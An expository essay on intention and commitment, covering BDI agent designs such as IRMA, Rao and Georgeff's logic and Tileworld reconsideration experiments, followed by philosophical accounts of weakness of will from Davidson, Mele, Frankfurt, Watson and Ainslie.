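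If she learns that part of her plan has become impossible, what she does next depends on why she included that part. If the bookstore has closed, she still intends to read the book, so she has to find another way to get it. If the part was not a means to anything else she intends, she doesn't have to replace it. But she included it to satisfy some desire, and if she still has that desire, she may act on it when another opportunity comes up.

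### The filter and the override

Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned the theory into a design for software agents, which later became known as IRMA. The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, its intentions and a library of methods for getting things done. It then reasons in four steps:

1. **New options arise.** Some are means to something the agent already intends. Others come from changes in its surroundings, which may bring opportunities or threats.
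2. **A filter removes incompatible options.** It checks each option against the agent's existing plans and beliefs.
3. **An override lets some of them back in.** It works alongside the filter and contains a set of conditions under which an incompatible option deserves attention anyway. If an option meets one of them, the agent reopens the part of its plan that conflicts with it.
4. **Deliberation compares what remains.** The agent uses its beliefs and desires to choose, and its choice becomes a new intention.

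The filter saves effort only if it is much quicker than deliberation, so it may have to be crude. For instance, it could check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accept that such a filter might let through some incompatible options and block some compatible ones.

Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. A terminal has a faulty display, and Rosie assumes that the picture tube has burned out, so it brings a new tube and intends to fit it.

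Suppose Rosie finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind next to the terminal. Fitting the spare is incompatible with fitting the tube Rosie brought. The difference between the tubes is too small to trigger the override, so the filter removes the option of fitting the spare, and Rosie fits its own tube without comparing the two.

Now suppose Rosie finds that the tube is fine and the contrast is turned off. Turning up the contrast is also incompatible with its plan to replace the tube. But tubes are expensive, and the designer has set the override to respond when a much cheaper repair is available. Rosie compares the two repairs, gives up its plan and turns up the contrast.

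Reopening a question doesn't always change the answer. Bratman and colleagues describe six versions of the story:

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Yes | It switches to a much cheaper repair |
| The old tube can be repaired, which is slightly better than replacing it | Yes | It switches, but gains less than the time it spent deciding was worth |
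| The old tube can be repaired but will probably fail again soon | Yes | It keeps its plan, having wasted time |
| A spare tube, worse than its own | No | It loses nothing |
| A spare tube, slightly better than its own and easy to compare | No | It misses a worthwhile improvement |
| A spare tube, slightly better than its own but slow to compare | No | It misses an improvement that would have cost more than it was worth |

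Rosie is *cautious* in the first three cases, because it reconsiders, and *bold* in the other three. In the last case, Rosie uses the worse tube even though it knows about the better one and would have chosen it after comparing them. Bratman and colleagues say this doesn't count against its design, because comparing and switching would together have been worse than carrying on. So a sensible agent may sometimes act on an intention that doesn't match the ranking it would have reached by thinking longer.

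A designer can't eliminate all the bad cases, because Rosie will waste more time if it reconsiders more readily and miss more improvements if it reconsiders less readily. An override triggered only by worthwhile changes would solve the problem, but then Rosie could adopt every option that triggered it and would have no need to deliberate. Cariani adds that the override has to use less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything.

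The 1988 design lets the designer decide what goes into the override. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent could adjust its own settings, becoming harder to interrupt if it notices that its deliberation is achieving nothing, and easier to interrupt if it is missing too many opportunities. In a later article on the stability of intention, Bratman suggests that it may be right to judge a software planner's habits of reconsideration entirely by their results, though he defends a more restricted approach for people.

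Cariani proposes a more specific rule, that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect the agent can check with almost no effort. In one of his examples, someone living near Washington has booked a trip to New York to see a musical, and then one of their favourite artists announces a Washington concert that clashes with it. Under his rule, knowing that the artist is a favourite could be enough reason to reconsider. The person doesn't first have to compare the two weekends, with their train tickets and hotel bills, because that comparison is the deliberation they are deciding whether to start.

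The rule will produce some false alarms, because an option can be excellent in one respect and hopeless in the others. A false alarm wastes only some time, since the person can reconsider and still go to New York. It is harder to decide how valuable an option must be to prompt reconsideration. A low threshold would have the theatregoer rethinking the trip every week.

### Intentions as sets of possible futures

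Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff formalized the theory in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991). They represent a possible world as a tree with one past and a branching future, where the branches are the agent's choices. The agent doesn't know everything about the world it is in, so it considers several trees at once, one for each way the facts might be.

Their example is Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives, who can stand for the House again, run for the Senate or retire. Before choosing, he can commission an opinion poll on whether he should switch to the Senate. He is sure he would keep his House seat, but he doesn't know whether the poll would favour the switch or whether he would win a Senate race. The four combinations of these two unknowns give four worlds that Phil believes possible.

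We get from Phil's beliefs to his intentions by cutting branches off these trees:

- **Belief worlds** contain every choice he thinks he has, including retirement.
- **Goal worlds** contain only the choices he considers worth pursuing. Phil doesn't take retirement seriously, so those branches disappear.
- **Intention worlds** contain only the best of the remaining choices, according to whatever rule he uses to decide.

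Rao and Georgeff give a value of 300 to winning the Senate seat, 200 to keeping the House seat and 100 to losing the Senate race. Suppose Phil maximises expected value, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If his chance of winning the Senate race is *p*, running has an expected value of 300*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 + 200*p*. This is more than the 200 for keeping the House seat only if *p* is greater than one half.

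Now suppose a favourable poll would raise his chance above one half, an unfavourable one would leave it below, and the poll costs nothing. His best plan is to commission the poll and run for the Senate only if the result is favourable. In the two worlds where it is favourable, the only branch left is to take the poll and run. He loses in one of these worlds, but he intends to run there too, because when he has to decide, he can't distinguish it from the one in which he wins.

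Rao and Georgeff then restrict how the three sets can differ. Under a condition they call *strong realism*, every belief world contains a goal world, which is a copy of the same tree with the same past and possibly fewer branches. Every goal world contains an intention world in the same sense. Each goal world must also be contained in a belief world, and each intention world in a goal world.

Phil can't intend to take an option that he doesn't believe he has. If he intends to keep the option of running for the Senate, every intention world has a branch on which he runs. Each goal world contains an intention world, and each belief world contains a goal world, so they all have that branch too. But Phil can believe something without having it as a goal. For example, retirement is in all the belief worlds, but he has no goal of retiring.

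In a later paper, Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents*, compare strong realism with two alternatives:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Realism | If the agent believes something, it also desires it |
| Strong realism | If the agent desires something, it believes that it is an option |
| Weak realism | If the agent desires something, it doesn't believe that the opposite is inevitable |

Realism sounds absurd if "desire" has its ordinary meaning, since Thomason's hiker believes she will get wet but doesn't want to. It makes more sense if the agent's "desires" are everything true in the futures it is choosing among, including the parts it dislikes. The other two conditions differ over the customer who would like a decaf but doesn't know whether there is any. Under strong realism, she can't have decaf as a goal until she believes it is an option. Under weak realism, she can, unless she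 is certain she will go without.

Rao and Georgeff say that an agent can have many incompatible desires at once, as when a controller wants to land two aircraft at certain times and also get the most use out of the runway. But the axioms they adopt require desires to be consistent, so the "desires" of their logic are in practice closer to goals. Branching time makes this requirement less strict than it sounds. Phil can consistently want to keep open both the option of standing for the House and the option of running for the Senate, because the two are on different branches and he doesn't need a future in which he does both.

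A bigger difficulty is that the theory is about agents with limited time, while the logic describes agents that draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. Rao and Georgeff admit that no program could carry out the reasoning the logic requires. Their working systems keep only simple beliefs about the present and choose among plans a programmer wrote in advance.

### When to give up an intention

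A theory of commitment also has to say when the commitment ends. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three strategies, and Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, give a short statement of when each one abandons a goal. Here they are, applied to a traveller who is flying to a meeting:

| Strategy | The agent gives up when | The airline cancels the flight | The meeting is called off |
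|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or that success is impossible | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | Either of these is true, or its reason for wanting the goal has gone | Drops it | Drops it |

Rao and Georgeff define a blindly committed agent as one that rejects any change in its beliefs that would conflict with its intention. The traveller would refuse to believe that the airline had cancelled the flight, the kind of wishful thinking that Thomason's logic is meant to prevent.

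Open-minded commitment seems the most sensible for people, but Rao and Georgeff don't recommend one strategy for every purpose. They used single-minded commitment in OASIS, an air-traffic system under trial at Sydney airport in the mid-1990s. One part of the system worked out the best order for incoming aircraft to land and kept to it until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed the next one could arrive on time. On the standard view in decision theory, it should have recalculated the whole order each time the wind changed, even if every aircraft could still meet its landing time.

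Commitment is more complicated when one goal serves another. Sardina and Padgham imagine a thirsty agent who goes to a shop to buy a can of soda. The soda has sold out, but the shop has bottled water. They point out that AgentSpeak, a widely used agent language, allows the agent to give up on quenching her thirst, while an earlier language they had worked on could leave her waiting for a soda delivery. They designed a new version in which she drops the soda and buys the water, because her commitment to the soda should last only as long as soda is a good way to deal with her thirst.

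These strategies don't settle what an agent should do when it discovers a better option. When Rosie finds the contrast turned off, it could still replace the tube and the display still needs repair, so a single-minded robot would fit the new tube anyway. The agent therefore also needs a policy on how often to look at alternatives.

### Bold and cautious agents in simulation

Researchers began testing such policies in the early 1990s. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world in which an agent moves around a grid, filling holes with tiles. Holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear while it works. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best policy to depend on the environment, so they made the rate of change and other conditions adjustable.

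David Kinny and Michael Georgeff's 1991 paper *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulation in which an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsider often, and varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. The study's best-known finding is that boldness works well when the world changes slowly, but caution becomes more useful as it changes faster. A cautious agent notices sooner that its hole has gone or that a nearer one has appeared, but it also plans more often, so slow planning hurts it more.

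In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the study in a more demanding version of the Tileworld. Agents in the original had very little to deliberate about because they had only one kind of goal. In the new version, they also had to maintain their fuel supply and stockpile tiles, and they scored more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination.

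More committed agents generally did better. The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed one was small when the world changed slowly, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank again. It was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. Pollack's explanation is that in a slow world there are few new options to filter out and plenty of time to consider them. As the world speeds up, time spent deliberating does more harm, but so does missing a good opportunity, and eventually the second harm becomes as large as the first. Beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed didn't improve its score.

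Ten years after Kinny and Georgeff's work, *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) compared bold and cautious agents with one that chose for itself when to reconsider. The agents moved on a 20-by-20 grid and scored by reaching holes before they disappeared. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 steps of the world's clock. At the fastest setting, the clock advanced about 80 steps for each move an agent made, so a hole lasted for roughly 3 to 12 moves. Many holes would therefore disappear before an agent could reach them.

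The bold agent finished each plan before making another, while the cautious agent replanned before every move. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it once the rate of change reached about 28. When making a plan took four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the most, because it spent four steps planning for every step it moved. A bold agent on a ten-step route would plan for four steps and then move for ten.

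The third agent kept heading for its chosen hole if the hole was nearer than a threshold, and otherwise reconsidered. The threshold was the average distance to a square on the grid, divided by the number of new holes expected to have appeared since the agent last deliberated. For example, if the average distance is 10 steps and two new holes are expected, the threshold is 5, so the agent keeps going if its hole is three steps away but reconsiders if it is eight steps away.

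When planning took no time, this agent beat both of the others at every rate of change. As planning became slower, its score came close to the bold agent's, with far fewer moves. This is good evidence that a fixed level of commitment is worse than one that responds to circumstances, at least in the Tileworld. But Schut and Wooldridge told the agent how quickly holes appeared, and this rate didn't change during a trial, whereas a person deciding whether to rethink a career isn't told how quickly their circumstances will change.

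They also found that the agent became less committed as planning became slower. This is surprising, since slow planning should be a reason to plan less often. They explain that more can change while the agent is planning, so it needs to check again sooner. The rule they used in the Tileworld may also play a part because, unlike their general theory, it doesn't subtract a penalty for the time spent deliberating.

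Cariani thinks that most proposals since 1988 have been too closely tied to a particular task or have needed too much computation. The Tileworld rule, for example, is tied to its task because it works with distances to holes. A general method that estimated the value of deliberating in every situation would risk needing too much computation.

### How software selects intentions now

Later designers kept the vocabulary of beliefs, desires and intentions but often left out the override. In Schut and Wooldridge's program, for instance, the agent first decides whether to reconsider, and generates new options only if it does. In the 1988 design, the agent generates options first, and a particular option may cause it to reconsider.

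The word "filter" has also changed meaning. In their survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) describe a standard process in which the agent generates desires from its beliefs and existing intentions, and a filter then selects the realistic and achievable ones to become its intentions. Bratman and colleagues' filter only reduced the number of options the agent had to deliberate about. In most of the newer systems, a programmer has written the plans in advance, and the agent usually pursues an intention by choosing one of them to carry out.

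Researchers now use learned models for many parts of this process. One proposal that Agiollo and Omicini discuss would use generative AI to help manage an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions while keeping them as separate components. Many agents based on large language models lack these components. They store a description of the world as text, which the model processes to determine what to do next. Agiollo and Omicini think this text can serve as beliefs, but they object to the growing habit of ignoring the distinctions between beliefs, goals and intentions altogether. They say this habit may do no harm in simple systems with few agents but generally weakens the engineering of intelligent systems.

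An agent of this type could still have something like an intention if its text includes a plan and the model treats the plan as settled. Whether the model does this depends on the model itself and on how the designer uses it. Without a separate check, the model receives options that conflict with the plan along with everything else, and nothing in the design ensures that it will keep to the plan.

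## Why people act against their own ranking

Someone can rank her options, intend to take the best one, and then do something else. Harsanyi's smoker, for example, decides to quit and then lights a cigarette. People tend not to reconsider their intentions, but the smoker may have acted against his without reconsidering it. He may still think, with the cigarette in his hand, that he ought to put it down.

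Some philosophers doubt that this description can be accurate. They hold that people who act freely do what they most want, and that people most want what they judge best. If both claims are true, nobody freely acts against their own judgement.

### The claim that the strongest desire always wins

The *law of desire* is the claim that people always act on their strongest desire. Barnes, in *An Argument for the Law of Desire* (2019), limits it to *proximal* motivation, or motivation to do something right away. So a student who wants a degree more than anything else but spends tonight at the cinema is not a counterexample. Barnes thinks the law threatens human freedom, because it leaves people little ability to do otherwise given their motivation. Barnes also finds that philosophers had debated how to state the law but had not argued that it is true, and tries to supply an argument.

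The best-known objection is that the law is empty, as Watson argued about explaining Jack's smoking by his stronger desire. In his blog post *Dimensions of Desire* (2008), Richard Chappell calls the law "either trivial or false". It is trivial if we rank desires by their eventual effect on behaviour. If we rank them by something else, such as how intensely a person feels them, the law has exceptions and so is false. Chappell adds that small changes in a situation probably alter many decisions. If moving the biscuits to the front of the cupboard changes which desire counts as strongest, desires ranked by their effect on behaviour hardly exist before the action.

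A reader of the post compared the law of desire with laws about forces. We would learn little from the law that force equals mass times acceleration if acceleration were the only sign of a force. The law is useful because we can work out a force in other ways, such as from how far a spring has stretched. The comparison suggests that a defender of the law of desire needs some sign of a desire's strength other than the action itself.

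The law also needs careful wording. Mele (2013), in *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, gives two counterexamples to a version that Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith call a truism. On their version, whenever people do something intentionally, they want to do it more than anything else they believe they can do at the time. Joe most wants to dribble one basketball while tossing another into the air. He drops the second ball but keeps dribbling. He is dribbling intentionally, though dribbling alone was never what he most wanted. Ann is pedalling an exercise bike, reading an email and listening to the radio, all intentionally, and she can't want each of these more than she wants the other two.

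Mele instead proposes that whenever people act intentionally, they do, *or try to do*, what they are most strongly motivated to do at the time. Joe is trying to do his two-ball trick. Ann is doing all three things together, which is what she most wants.

### Strength as a power to cause action

Mele's account, which Burdman adopts, avoids the charge of emptiness because it holds that a desire has its causal power whether or not the person acts on it. A losing desire is like a magnet that pulls on a nail while a stronger magnet holds the nail in place. Mele distinguishes this power from felt intensity with the example of Carol, a psychiatrist who feels an intense urge to sleep with a patient. Her desire not to do so produces little feeling, but it may be stronger because it has more power over what she does.

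The account leads to a puzzle about self-control. Fred is holding a cookie and most wants to eat it straight away, though he judges that he shouldn't. If people always act on their strongest motivation, how can he stop himself? Kennett and Smith answer that he can't do it by *acting*, because he has no stronger desire to cause an act of self-control. But an image of the cookie as a lump of fat might come to mind without his doing anything and weaken his desire before he takes a bite.

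Mele thinks Fred can do more than wait for a helpful image, because acting takes time and a person can still stop during that time. A driver about to turn left can hold back when a dog runs into the road. Similarly, Fred might tell himself to stop, and by the time he would have taken a bite, eating the cookie may no longer be what he is most motivated to do. Ian is watching golf on television when he judges that he should be working. Mele's version of the law allows him to do several things at once, so he can try to talk himself out of watching while he watches.

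Chandra Sripada (2012) thinks that self-control sometimes works without any such shift in motivation. On his account, the mind has a deliberative system and an emotional system, and only the deliberative system can use willpower. Willpower can block a desire even while that desire remains the stronger one. His evidence comes from exposure therapy, which treats fears by having people face them. After a dozen sessions, a man called Paul, who has a severe fear of heights, climbs down the fire escape of a tall building in a harness. Such patients often report distress above 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Sripada concludes that throughout the descent, Paul's strongest desire is to retreat.

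Mele replies that distress measures how strongly someone feels, not how strongly the feeling influences action. Therapists also teach patients that a racing heart doesn't mean they are in danger, so the usual connection between feeling afraid and being motivated to flee may have weakened. Paul has also changed a great deal in twelve sessions. Before therapy, he turned down his ideal job because he would have had to ride in a glass lift. If we could measure motivation exactly, Mele would say that Paul's motivation to take the next step down is 51 and his motivation not to is 49, and Sripada would say the reverse. We can't tell from Paul's distress scores who is right.

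This dispute shows that Mele's claim isn't true by definition. Sripada's account contradicts it, and Mele accepts that evidence could favour Sripada. He also allows that some mechanism between desire and action might be biased, so that people sometimes act on the weaker desire. But the claim predicts little at present, as the example of 51 and 49 shows. We can't measure causal power before the action, so we have to wait to see whether Paul climbs down.

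Mele also rejects Sripada's view that willpower always serves a person's judgement. He describes Bruce, a boy who has agreed to help friends break into a neighbour's house, though he judges it best not to. Bruce is frightened, but he masters his fear and picks the lock. He uses self-control to do what he intends, against his own ranking.

### When judging what one wants makes it so

So far we have treated the strength of a desire as something that predicts or explains what a person does. But people also ask themselves what they most want. Baker (2017), in *The verdictive organization of desire*, takes this as a question about which of one's desires is strongest, and notes that a person's judgement about it sometimes guides action. He argues that this judgement can sometimes be *verdictive*, meaning that it partly determines what the person most wants and so makes itself true.

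Suppose a diner is wavering between a curry and a fish stew, and neither desire is clearly stronger. When she concludes, "What I really want is the curry," she may be helping to settle what she wants rather than reporting a preference she already had. Similarly, a referee's decision helps determine whether a goal counts.

This would also help explain how a person's desires come to be ranked before she acts. How strongly or how often she feels each desire doesn't settle the ranking, but she may complete it by asking herself what she wants and answering. This also explains why it is useful to deliberate about one's own desires, which it wouldn't be if she only had to wait for the strongest one to move her.

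Baker claims only that the judgement sometimes *partly* settles what someone wants. If it always settled the matter, nobody could be wrong about what they wanted, and people often are. A man who says he most wants to learn the piano but never touches the one in his living room is probably wrong about what he wants. The smoker is harder to classify, because his judgement in favour of quitting may strengthen his desire to quit without making it strong enough to stop him smoking on Saturday night.

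### Davidson's puzzle

Donald Davidson gave the problem of weakness of will its modern form in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970). In one of his examples, a man has just got into bed after a hard day when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. Missing one night will do no harm and getting up will spoil his rest, so he judges that, all things considered, he should stay in bed. He gets up and brushes them anyway. Weakness of will often involves giving in to pleasure or doing something wrong, but this man acts against his judgment out of a tidy habit.

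As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains, Davidson has three requirements for a weak-willed action. The person does it intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to him, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. The puzzle is that three claims each look true:

1. If someone wants to do A more than B and believes he is free to do either, he will do A intentionally if he does either of them intentionally.
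2. If someone judges that it would be better to do A than B, he wants to do A more than B.
3. People sometimes perform weak-willed actions.

The man judges that it would be better to stay in bed. By claim 2, he wants to stay in bed more than he wants to brush his teeth. By claim 1, he stays in bed if he intentionally does either. But he intentionally brushes his teeth, so it seems one of the claims must be false.

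R. M. Hare had rejected the third. He argued that judgements about what one ought to do are meant to guide conduct, so they must answer the question "What shall I do?" Only a command to oneself answers that question, and accepting such a command sincerely means carrying it out if one can. On this view, a person who seems weak-willed either couldn't act on the judgement or didn't really hold it, perhaps meaning only that most people would say he ought to act that way.

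Some people lose control of themselves when they act against their own ranking, but not everyone does. J. L. Austin described helping himself to two portions of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner where there was one for each guest. He didn't lose control or snatch at the dish, and he observed that people often give in to temptation calmly and "even with finesse".

Hare thought the only alternative was to treat judgements about what is best like any other judgements. Rejecting the option one thinks best would then be no stranger than picking up a stone that isn't the roundest one nearby. But it clearly is stranger, because people deliberate about what is best in order to decide what to do, and few care about the roundness of stones.

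Davidson tries to keep all three claims by separating two kinds of judgement. Most judgements people make while deliberating are *conditional*, because they compare options in light of some consideration. Michael Bratman's character Sam is depressed and drinking wine late at night, though he has to get up early with a clear head. He might think it is better to stop in light of the early start, and better to carry on in light of his mood. These judgements don't contradict each other, and neither settles what he should do.

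Sam can also judge that, in light of *everything* he considers relevant, it is better to stop. Davidson says this judgement is still conditional. It is about which option his reasons support, and Sam hasn't yet concluded *unconditionally* that stopping is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares him to a detective who thinks all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard but hasn't concluded that Mustard did it.

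Davidson's first two claims are about unconditional judgements. By his definition, a weak-willed action conflicts only with a conditional judgement, so all three claims can be true. Tenenbaum adds that, on Davidson's account, the weak-willed agent also accepts an unconditional judgement favouring what he does. Sam, in Davidson's example, therefore thinks that all his reasons taken together favour stopping, but concludes that drinking is better.

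Sam's drinking against his own judgment involves no logical contradiction, but Davidson still considers it irrational. It breaks what he calls the *principle of continence*, that people should do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. Sam has a reason to drink, since it will cheer him up for an hour, but he has none that he himself would accept for drinking *rather than stopping*, so he can't fully make sense of what he is doing.

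### Does the solution only rephrase the problem?

Bratman's Sam doesn't fit Davidson's account. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to stop, but he is drinking anyway. He seems to have concluded unconditionally that stopping is best, which Davidson has to deny.

C. C. W. Taylor makes a more general complaint in *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980), that Davidson's solution merely rephrases the problem. If we accept Davidson's distinction, we can still ask how anyone could act against an unconditional judgement, which Davidson's first two claims rule out. Taylor would reject the second claim, that if people judge one action better than another, they want to do it more. He thinks Plato accepted this claim because Plato took people to be mainly self-interested, and Hare because he thought value judgements imply desires. Taylor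 rejects both reasons and looks for a subtler connection between judgement, desire and behaviour.

Taylor's objection seems right about Sam, but the distinction has more merit than the objection suggests. Some people do weigh everything up without reaching a conclusion. Someone who has listed every reason to leave a job, and agrees that they are decisive, may still not have decided that leaving is better. Davidson's account fits that person well, but for all three claims to hold, it would have to fit everyone who acts against their own judgement, and it doesn't.

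There is also independent evidence against the second claim. Burdman recalls Michael Stocker's example of a depressed man who thinks he deserves nothing good and wants bad things to happen to him. Stocker argued that mood, energy and interest affect how strongly people are motivated by what they value. Mele thinks a reward that seems close can motivate a person much more than the value they place on it would justify.

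If the second claim is false, a desire can guide action without being at the top of the person's ranking. But the more the desire's strength differs from how she ranks it, the more she seems compelled. If a woman is horrified by what she is doing but does it anyway, we may wonder whether she is acting freely. In *Skepticism about Weakness of Will* (1977), Gary Watson doubts that we can distinguish weak people from compelled people by saying that the weak could have resisted and chose not to. He suggests instead that the weak give in to desires that a person with normal self-control would have resisted, while compulsive desires would defeat even normal self-control. On his view, both may be unable to resist at the time, but we can fairly expect the weak person to have developed more control.

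Acting against one's judgement can also turn out well, because the judgement may be wrong. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't bring himself to do it. His judgement relied on the supposed property rights of Jim's owner and left out his own affection for Jim. In an example from Nomy Arpaly, Emily has always thought it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry. She ignores her growing restlessness and sadness, though they are good evidence that the subject doesn't suit her. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgement but in line with most of her other beliefs and desires.

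Arpaly concludes that acting against one's judgement can be rational. Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily still reasons badly, since she decides that the reasons favour staying and then leaves. Both can be right, because Arpaly is assessing what Emily does and the defenders are assessing how she reasons. Emily's reasons support leaving, but she leaves without recognising that they do. Her sadness may be a better guide to what she wants than her stated ranking.

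### Which want is the person's own?

In his 1971 essay, Frankfurt discusses the desires people have about their own desires. For example, a doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand her patients better, without wanting the craving to make her take it. When someone wants a desire to be *effective*, so that it moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*. The doctor wants to have the craving, but she has no second-order volition for it to be effective.

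He then compares three addicts with the same physical craving:

- The *unwilling* addict has a desire to take the drug and a desire not to take it, and he wants the desire not to take it to win. It loses.
- The *wanton* addict may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one moves him.
- The *willing* addict wants the craving to move him, and would try to restore it if it faded.

When the unwilling addict takes the drug, Frankfurt says, a force other than his own moves him, though the craving is his in the ordinary sense that he has it. The wanton does not care which desire wins, so neither is more his own than the other. The willing addict has the will he wants, but Frankfurt denies that it is free because the match is a coincidence. As Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains, he would take the drug whatever his second-order volition was.

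Real addicts may rarely be as helpless as the unwilling addict. Burdman reports that they can typically resist any single craving. A person who resists nineteen cravings in a day and gives in to the twentieth has a similar conflict, but he has some power to resist each one.

Watson objects in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order volitions are only more desires. If the unwilling addict can be a wanton about his desire to smoke or drink, he can also be a wanton about his second-order desires. Adding a third level, at which he wants to want to want something, only raises the same problem again. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one of his desires. Watson thinks this is arbitrary unless we can say what gives the commitment its authority.

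Gary Watson replaces Harry Frankfurt's levels of desire with a distinction between *valuing* and *desiring*. A person's valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her beliefs, produce her judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that move her to act. The two largely agree in a free agent, but they can differ. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. Neither assigns any value to doing so, even for a moment, so these desires are not values that other values outweigh.

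In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson admitted that his 1975 account had been too rationalistic. People sometimes embrace an option wholeheartedly without judging it best. Someone may know that a third evening of dancing this week isn't the best use of her time and still go gladly, without feeling that the desire is alien to her. The account also has difficulty with Huck Finn. It implies that Huck's belief that he should turn Jim in is more his own than the affection that stops him, but most readers would say the opposite.

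Harsanyi takes a view close to Watson's and thinks that Jack really prefers to quit. But if an addict decides after careful thought to carry on, Harsanyi accepts that as the addict's real preference. His example is patients with painful illnesses, most of whom would presumably want to keep taking their painkillers. He doesn't think people who compulsively wash their hands dozens of times a day show a real preference, even though their behaviour may be partly voluntary.

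The example in this table is a smoker who judges it best to quit and wants the desire to quit to determine what they do, but smokes anyway. Mele, Davidson and Baker write about what causes or justifies actions, not about ownership, so their places in the table are inferences from their views.

| | The want that is the smoker's own | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Quitting | He wants this desire to move him |
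| Watson | Quitting | It expresses what he values |
| Harsanyi | Quitting | His considered judgement supports it |
| Davidson | Both, though only quitting has his full support | He has a reason for each, but no reason to prefer smoking |
| Mele | Both, with smoking the stronger | Power over action and evaluation are separate |
| Baker | Whichever he most wants | His judgement can help to settle this, but may not settle it alone |

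Frankfurt and Watson would disagree about a smoker who judges it best to quit but doesn't want to be someone who acts on such sensible judgements, and hopes his desire to smoke will determine what he does. The desire to quit is his own by Watson's 1975 test, whereas Frankfurt's test picks out the desire to smoke.

### How waiting can reverse a ranking

Mele's remark about nearby rewards suggests that timing alone could explain some of these cases. The psychiatrist George Ainslie developed this idea in *Specious Reward* (1975) and later work. He argues that people and animals discount delayed rewards *hyperbolically*. In its simplest form, the rule is

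value = amount / (1 + delay).

Suppose someone values a reward at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days, and she can have either 50 or, five days later, 100. Ten days before the smaller reward is available, she values it at 50/11, or 4.55, and the larger at 100/16, or 6.25, so she prefers to wait for the larger. When the smaller reward is available immediately, she values it at the full 50 and the larger at 100/6, or 16.7, so she now prefers to take the 50.

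| Days until the smaller reward | Value of 50 | Value of 100, five days later | She favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.55 | 6.25 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 2 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 16.7 | 50 |

She switches when 50/(1 + *t*) equals 100/(6 + *t*), which happens at *t* = 4. Only time has passed between day ten and day zero, and she has learned nothing new about either reward.

Impatience alone doesn't have this effect. If she instead took 10 percent off a reward's value for each day of delay, which is called *exponential* discounting, the rewards would be worth 17.4 and 20.6 ten days before the smaller one was due, and 50 and 59 when it was immediate. The larger would always be worth about 1.18 times as much as the smaller, so she would never switch. Under the hyperbolic rule, the first few days of delay reduce a reward's value much more than later ones do. A five-day wait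 divides the value of an immediate reward by six, but it reduces the value of one already ten days away by less than a third.

These numbers reflect steeper discounting than most people show for money, but the reversal also occurs in experiments. Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, offered people pairs of real rewards and varied the delays. As the delays to both rewards got shorter, 34 of 36 participants switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one.

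A preference for immediate payment doesn't explain every change of mind over time. For *Time Consistency* (2015), the economist Yoram Halevy asked people to choose between earlier and later payments, then asked them again weeks later. At least half chose consistently. Among those who didn't, about half had shown no special preference for immediate payment when they compared different dates in a single sitting, so their preferences had changed for some other reason.

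Hyperbolic discounting gives a different account of weakness of will from Davidson's. The woman may rank the 50 first when she takes it, and if so she acts against only her earlier ranking. She is like Sam only if she still judges that it would be better to wait. Holton uses "weakness of will" to mean giving up a resolution too readily, whether or not the person still judges it best to keep it, and she would be weak-willed in that sense. He thought this was the ordinary meaning, but other philosophers questioned this and he later became less sure himself (Stroud and Svirsky 2019, *Notes to Weakness of Will*).

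On Ainslie's view, neither want is more the woman's own than the other. He describes a person as a series of interests that dominate at different times and have to bargain with one another. The interest in the 100 dominates early on, so it has to act before the interest in the 50 takes over.

People can protect a decision from later temptation by making the tempting option less attractive or unavailable. In Mele's example, someone decides on Wednesday to work late on Friday and emails his friends to say that he won't be at the pub. On Friday, knowing they would make fun of him if he turned up helps to keep him at his desk. Some pigeons can do something similar. In a 1974 experiment, Ainslie offered ten of them a small amount of food at once if they pecked a key, or more food later if they didn't. Most pecked on over 95 percent of trials. He then added a key they could peck beforehand to stop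 the tempting one from becoming available, and three of the ten learned to peck it consistently.

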